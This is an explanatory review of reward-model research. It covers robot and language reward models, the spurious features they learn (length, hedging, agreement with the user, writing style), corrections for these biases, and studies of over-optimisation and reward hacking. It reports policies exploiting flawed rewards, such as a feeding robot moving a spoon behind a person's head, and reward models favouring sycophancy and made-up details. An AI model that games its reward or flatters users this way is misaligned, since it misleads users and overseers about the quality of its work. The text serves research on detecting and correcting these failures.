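Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, ran a more direct test. They trained a reward model, Robometer, on over a million videos of people and 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. It is hard to say what progress score a half-failed attempt deserves at each moment. Robometer therefore learns progress scores from successful videos, and uses failures by learning to pick the better of two videos, such as a success and a failure at the same task. These comparisons need no extra human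 labelling because the outcomes are already recorded.

Other comparisons use only successful videos. In some, the worse video is a successful one with part of it played in reverse, so that the robot appears to undo its work. In others, the worse video shows a robot doing a different task from the one in the instructions.

The team trained versions of the model with and without these ingredients and measured how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ranking.

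| Training | Simulated tasks | Real robots in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons made from successful videos | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons that include real or simulated failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Failures improved the ranking in both settings. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.54 means the model orders 77% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. On real robots, however, most of the improvement came from the comparisons that needed no failures, so a developer without failure data can get a good part of the benefit without collecting any. In the simulated test, the team added 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes, which more than doubled the data. They did not try adding the same number of extra successes, so some of the jump from 0.74 to 0.92 may come from having more examples.

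Better rankings carried over to training. In simulation, robots learned two unfamiliar tasks faster with the full model than with the versions trained without failure data. On a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve a policy that initially succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when a rival model, RoboReward, supplied the reward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Because the two models differ in much more than failure data, this result is evidence for Robometer as a whole rather than for the failure data in particular.

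Collecting robot failures on purpose is slow and expensive. The robot has to spill, drop or break things in real time, and someone has to clean up and reset the scene, whereas a language model can write thousands of bad answers in minutes at no risk to anyone. Tian and colleagues therefore mainly ask companies and laboratories to stop discarding the failure data they already have. They see simulated failures as a supplement, because simulators still handle complex physical contact and rare accidents poorly.

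Some researchers would rather have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, which would allow pessimism without recording every kind of accident. Tian and colleagues reply that when the data contain only successes, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a model wrongly approves a failure. Pessimism also lowers a score only where the model is uncertain. A model that has learned to measure how far the lid has moved may have little uncertainty about a video in which the lid moves smoothly to the table and knocks over a bowl on the way.

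## Rewards that rely on the wrong features

A reward model trained only on robots' successful attempts may measure progress by how far a lid has moved, and miss a collision with a bowl. The distance is a spurious feature, meaning a property that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this reliance if the held-out comparisons contain the same association.

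Suppose a reward model gives a points to an answer for being correct and b points for being long. In every training pair, the better answer is both correct and long, and the worse one is neither. The comparisons then determine only the sum a + b. If the fitted gap is 2, the model may have learned a = 2 and b = 0, which correctly rewards only correctness, or a = 0 and b = 2, which rewards only length. Both versions predict every comparison equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind can't show which one the model learned. Their scores differ only when a policy writes a long wrong answer or a short correct one.

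### A spoon behind the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in simulated robots. One robot had to feed a person with a spoon, another had to scratch an itch on a person's arm, and a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. The researchers labeled the comparisons using the known true reward for each task, so human error did not affect the main results.

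To get attempts of varying quality, they took a well-trained policy and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. For each task, 324 attempts gave 52,326 training pairs, and 60 other attempts gave 1,770 test pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | True reward earned after training on learned reward | True reward earned after training on true reward | Success rates of the two policies |
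|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60.3% and 99.0% |
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10.0% and 82.7% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1.3% and 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked the bad policies above the good ones, so weak optimisation doesn't explain these results. The learned feeding reward gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124.

The feeding reward failed because it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. One of its inputs was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which might be −20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front, 0 at the mouth and +10 when it is 10 cm past. The true reward falls with distance in either direction, but most attempts approached from the front, so a reward that rises with this number ranks them well. It scores −20 below −5 and −5 below 0. However, it also scores +10 above 0, so the policy trained on it moved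 the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. Faster attempts in the training data had scored slightly higher on average, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. Such a bonus does little harm while speeds stay in a narrow range. For example, a bonus of 0.1 points per unit of speed would add at most 0.5 points to attempts with speeds below 5, but 10 points at a speed of 100. When the arm was not spinning, the reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach.

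The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Its reward model put too much weight on the movements of two joints, and had the same error about signed distance as the feeding robot's reward model.

More data helped in one task but not in another. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. For the reaching arm, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Some tasks are much less prone to the problem. When Tien and colleagues tested a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward favoured a bad policy only with the smallest dataset.

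### Distractors, noise and hidden information

The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which gave it more chances to learn a misleading association. The policy improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed these distractor inputs, and it did worse the more of them they left in. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model had learned the wrong association with an input that a correct reward needs.

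Random mistakes in the labels also led to worse policies. One simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry formula and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Another made no mistakes but skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. With either judge, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, yet the policies did far worse. More data from the error-prone judge seemed to do harm, even though random errors should matter less as data accumulate. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others trained on less data that reached 98.5%.

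A reward model can also lack information that the judge had. In one feeding test, the researchers hid the inputs that describe the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in 4% of trials. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% with the same inputs hidden, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. OpenAI's robot hand had the reverse problem, because the judges could not see what had happened.

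With the food inputs restored, the learned reward produced a 97.3% success rate in this test, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment. The feeding failure therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

Scratching was the hardest reward to learn. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had all the inputs it needed to identify a valid scratch, but more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple associations between a few inputs, which were available throughout each attempt, before it could learn a rule that combines many.

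The networks were small, and each result averages three training runs. The training attempts also came from degraded versions of a single good policy, which rarely went behind anyone's head. New comparisons of the robot's later behaviour would probably have corrected that particular mistake. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution did not correct it. The team used a second network to estimate the KL divergence, but the policy exploited errors in that estimate as well and performed even worse.

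### Length and hedging in language reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for spurious features in five public reward models for text. Three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are recent and score near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is right. A language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184, then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rate the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

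To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They accept that a direct correct answer should score higher than a hedged one, but a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one. They used four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one, normal length | Correct solution beats wrong one, padded | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
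|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |

The old model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that they overcorrected. Users might want a modest penalty for padding, but it should not make a model prefer a wrong solution to a correct one. Part of the drop in accuracy could also come from errors introduced during the rewriting.

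The newer models penalise length only in some cases. On RewardBench 2, their scores rose with response length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because longer responses to varied requests are often better. A single figure for length bias can therefore be misleading.

Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both versions of a mathematics answer were wrong, the newer models scored the confident version higher at least 94% of the time. Training on such scores rewards a policy for stating its guesses as facts. The size of the effect may be specific to this one stock phrase, though, and it varied with the questions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the Ai2 model scored hedged wrong answers above confident ones 63% of the time.

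### Agreement, answer position and writing style

Human labels can reward flattery, and current reward models reward agreement with the user even when they can identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that sentence added, the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time. The rates were 31% and 43% for the other two Skywork models, 58% for the Ai2 model and 63% for the DeBERTa model.

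An answer's position in a list should not affect its score. The researchers put the correct option in each position of a multiple-choice question in turn. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The bias depended heavily on the subject. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed between the first and last positions by 24 points on mathematics but not at all on a set of reasoning tasks.

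A reward model may also favour text that reads like the work of a particular language model. The researchers took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each one was under ten language models. They then compared each response's probability under one model with its median probability under the other nine, adjusting for length, so that text probable under every model would not count as one model's style. The correlations between this measure and the reward were generally weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. However, all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

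This bias differs from the values that reward models inherit from their base models, because it also appeared in Llama-based reward models. It is the least certain of the five, because the study did not control for response quality, and text in the style of that Qwen model may simply have been better.

### Projecting a bias out of the hidden state

If a network represents a spurious feature as a direction in its hidden representation, a developer can remove that direction without retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues find it with matched pairs, such as the same answer with and without a hedge. They average the hidden representations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the hidden representation of a new response, the corrected representation is

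h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α at 1, the correction removes everything in h that lies along p. If the reward comes from a scalar head with weights w, the new reward is

r′ = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

The reward therefore changes only if the response has the feature (p · h is not zero) and the head responds to it (w · p is not zero).

Suppose h has two entries, one for a confident tone and one for correctness, and the head weights them 2 and 1. A confident wrong answer, (1, 0), scores 2, and a hedged correct answer, (0, 1), scores 1. Removing the direction p = (1, 0) from h changes the scores to 0 and 1, so the correct answer now ranks higher. If p had pointed partly towards correctness, removing it would also have discarded some of the information about correctness.

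The method worked well for hedging and length. It brought the loss of accuracy from hedging to within 4 points of zero for every model. The Ai2 model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on normal ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell to about 46% on both padded and normal solutions, which confirms that it had relied entirely on length. Position bias shrank in some models but hardly changed in others. Applying several corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

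The method did not correct the models' bias towards agreeing with the user. On mathematics questions, it raised the rate at which the Ai2 model favoured users' wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. When the user suggested the right answer and the reward model would have chosen wrongly by itself, the model accepted the suggestion only 28% of the time, down from 96%. The models seem to represent agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one in much the same way. A linear classifier that used the hidden representation to distinguish the two scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On length, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Fein and colleagues expect style bias to be hard to correct as well, because style is difficult to separate from content and its effect varies from prompt to prompt.

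Removing the length direction improved the selected responses only slightly. In a best-of-64 test on new mathematics questions, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which few developers would now use. On open-ended prompts, responses chosen with the corrected reward beat those chosen with the original 51–54% of the time for four of the reward models, but 46% for the Ai2 model.

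### When one bias replaces another

Spurious features often go together, so a developer who removes one may push the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by adding a length penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the reward came from the Llama-based Skywork model:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

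They trained four policies at each of three penalty sizes. They tested each policy on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and on trivia questions, for which it also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of responses, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 41% |
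| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as the researchers intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed close to the original model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the rise in confidence or the drop in accuracy.

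Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of hedging. Hedges add length, and the reward model already scores them down, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The explanation also fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which accounted for 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between the two widened. Results varied widely among the four policies with the largest penalty, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

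Features other than confidence are also tied to length. The team separately analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after the team adjusted for differences between models and posts. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user challenged it.

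### Why a fixed test set cannot confirm a cure

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, for example by measuring whether the reward still rises with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a correction that stops the reward from relying on a wrong feature from one that makes it rely on a different wrong feature. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every response and the learned reward before and after the correction.

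Their proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the learned reward is the sum of all three. The correction removes length from the learned reward. In the test set the features are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to do exactly what it should. But the policy starts from its own distribution of responses, in which the features may be correlated. If that distribution is normal and each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the correction changes the optimised policy's average for any other feature by

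−(correlation of that feature with length) / β

where β is the size of the KL penalty. A policy that stops seeking length loses whatever came with length in its own responses. The four starting policies below give identical results on the test set, with β set to 1 and the small correlation in the third row set to 0.1.

| Outcome of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
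|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Cure with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The paper counts any shift in another spurious feature as substitution if quality does not improve. The third row therefore qualifies even though confidence falls, whereas the word "substitution" suggests that it would rise. The proof would also work with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence would then rise.

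The theorem shows that a fixed test can miss the difference, but it doesn't show that it usually does. It also applies only when the test responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the effect of optimisation by weighting each response by e^(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that are rare in the sample.

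Correcting for length can reduce the correlation between reward and length across prompts without reducing it among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-n compares. A correction published by Huang and colleagues in 2025 fits a smooth curve to reward against length, then subtracts the curve. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics questions, the correction lowered the Ai2 model's best-of-64 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

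### What evidence would confirm a cure

To confirm that a correction worked, a developer has to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare their outputs. Either best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning can produce these policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the change in true reward and the change in every other spurious feature are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. A cure raises the true reward and leaves the other spurious features unchanged.

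They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families. The judge used to measure the true reward should not share the reward model's criteria, because it would then share the model's errors. Even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no effect on accuracy. In reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, shrinking every gap to a quarter has the same effect as making β four times as large. The policy would stay much closer to its starting point, and a developer might attribute an improvement to removing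 the bias when it came from weaker optimisation.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none that had all the evidence needed. With five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Among these is the projection method, which had this result for the Ai2 model on open-ended prompts. For 12 others, researchers measured an improvement in the policy's output but did not track the other spurious features. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. Many of these methods may work, but the published results don't establish whether they do.

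### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer can also address the problem during training by adding pairs that break the misleading association. A counterfactual pair contains two versions of a response that differ in one chosen respect. If the difference shouldn't matter, the developer labels the pair a tie, which trains the model to give both versions similar rewards. In the example at the start of this section, one tie between a long and a short version of the same correct answer would require b to be 0. The original comparisons would then set a to its correct value, 2.

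Pairs that differ only in something important are useful too, such as a correct and an incorrect solution of the same length and style. The feeding robot's training data lacked a pair comparing a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head. A developer can also pair a good answer with an equally polished answer to a different question, so that the reward model can't tell them apart by polish alone.

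This approach may suit biases that projection does not remove well. Removing one direction treats all agreement with the user alike, whereas training pairs can label agreement as better when the user is right and worse when the user is wrong. A network with enough capacity can then learn a rule that depends on the context. The examples that Fein and colleagues built to measure biases could serve as such training data.

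Changing only one thing about a text is hard. A language model that lengthens an answer may also make it more cautious or introduce an error, and a tie label would then teach the reward model to ignore those changes too. Changing the data can also overcorrect, as the newer reward models' tendency to score padded answers lower suggests. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses weakened the link between reward and length, but it also lowered overall accuracy, and the reward model failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. This is only indirect evidence about counterfactual training, because balancing selects existing pairs rather than rewriting them.

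The developer also has to know which features to vary, and counterfactual rewriting can help to find them. Another audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe changed one attribute of a response at a time while keeping its length the same, then compared the Llama-based Skywork model's scores with a strong language model's judgements. Of 17 suspected attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that the language model judged unfavourably, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words. A developer could turn each of these into new training pairs, but would still have to optimise a policy against the retrained reward to see what the policy exploits next.

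## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

When a policy trains on a learned reward for long enough, the true reward often starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising, as Stiennon and colleagues found when training models to summarise Reddit posts. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the learned reward. They often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tracking the true reward throughout training takes more human judgements than most teams can pay for.

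### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The labels contained no mistakes by the gold model's standard, so any fall in gold reward had to come from the proxy.

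Gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the highest-scoring on a small proxy was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the proxy's top response out of 30,000 to this one scored well on the gold model again, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

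The team described these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

Best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is not the KL penalty in the earlier formulas.

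For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it depends only on the number of responses, n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, then reaches zero at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
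| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred responses, and the decline after the peak is slow. The gain would return to zero only at a KL divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

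Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gain and before the gold reward fell. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

The best-of-n formula has unusually good support because the team chose it using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

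Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation did less damage. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not over-optimise sooner, since its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team tried only these two policy sizes.

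### Why optimisation selects errors

Suppose a response's proxy score is S = X + Z, where X is its true reward and Z is the proxy's error. Choosing responses with a high S favours both a high X and a high Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, we can calculate how much of the score is error on average.

First, split the true reward into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, X = kS + e, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score:

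Cov(X − kS, S) = Var(X) − k[Var(X) + Var(Z)] = 0

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With normal variables like these, a remainder uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so it averages zero at every score. Responses with a score of s therefore have an average true reward of ks. If the true rewards have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, then k is 0.8. On average, a response with a score of 5 has a true reward of 4 and an error of 1.

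This shrinkage makes optimisation disappointing but not harmful. k is always positive, so a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must have caused the decline they saw. They mainly suspect responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as far longer answers.

True reward can decline even if the proxy's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, provided the errors are larger for bad responses. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are ordinary, and their true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors on these responses have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are incoherent and have a true reward of −2. Labellers have seldom judged such text, so the proxy's errors on it have a standard deviation of 3.

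| Proxy score | Share of responses with this score that are incoherent | Their average true reward (all responses with this score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 23% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 84% | −1.1 |

Nearly all responses with scores up to about 3 are ordinary, and in this range the true reward rises with the score as the shrinkage formula predicts. Ordinary responses hardly ever score higher than that, but incoherent ones can if their scores contain a large error.

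### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the whole benefit of optimisation, even if they are independent of the true reward.

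When the error in a learned reward is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, an extreme score almost always comes from a huge error, so it is almost useless for predicting the true reward. As the developer demands higher scores, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the original policy's level. Unlike in the table above, it doesn't fall below that level.

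A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. Responses with errors above 1,000 are then one in a billion. If the policy produces them 1% of the time, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above one million in one response in 100,000, the average also rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a lighter tail, such as e^(−t), either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

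A policy with a tiny KL divergence behaves almost exactly as it did before training, so its true reward has hardly changed, however high its average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with both a tiny divergence and a high proxy reward exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit, as long as the true reward has no upper bound.

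To find out which case applies, the researchers used two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

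Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline in the 2022 experiment came from errors that depend on the true reward. This explanation fits the evidence, but they did not measure whether the errors depend on the true reward. They also note that a stronger search might have found a heavy tail, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the public ones.

### How much optimisation the data can support

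A developer who collects more comparisons can afford to optimise harder, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The model assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even a learner that found the best of them could gain no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. By a separate argument, a policy within K nats of its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, so the lower of the two limits applies.

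With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit is about 4.5 standard deviations. Squaring that number to 100 million raises the limit to only 6.2, because the logarithm doubles and its square root grows by a factor of about 1.4. The KL budget should therefore grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one only adds a risk of over-optimisation.

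The independence assumption is strong, since it means that judging one response reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models are built to generalise from judged responses to new ones, so the limit is not strict for them, and the experiments matter more than the proof.

The team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Results were similar when the team reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

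The experiments show clearly that returns diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The team added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the improvement may come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons. The team did not test the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

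### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO policies show the same rise and fall, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. Besides DPO, they tried the related methods IPO, which pulls the reward gap in each pair towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

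With all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the KL penalty was weak, win rates often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The 2022 formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-n both fitted the win rates well, so these results don't favour either.

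The cause is probably that DPO's loss barely constrains the probability of unjudged responses, a gap that Song and colleagues identified. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, while both compared sequences became less likely. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation on the summaries either. It changed the shape of the curve and may have worsened the decline.

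*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in larger chat models trained on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the original model rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply.

### Over-optimisation with language model judges

A judge that reads a rubric or writes out its reasons is also a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy learned from the choice with the DPO loss. The gold standard was a larger judge that they had trained on Reddit votes.

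In one run, the policy's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would choose the peak version's story over the final version's about 85% of the time. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to end if their judge reasoned before its verdict, and 60 if it gave only a verdict. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the reasoning may not have caused the larger drop.

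Even the gold ratings did not reveal an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. Experiments with a gold model measure how far a proxy departs from that model, and people may notice a decline in quality long before the gold ratings fall.

Rubric-based judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated one bias at a time by adding it on purpose. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a specific format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with two datasets,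 one on following instructions and one on health questions.

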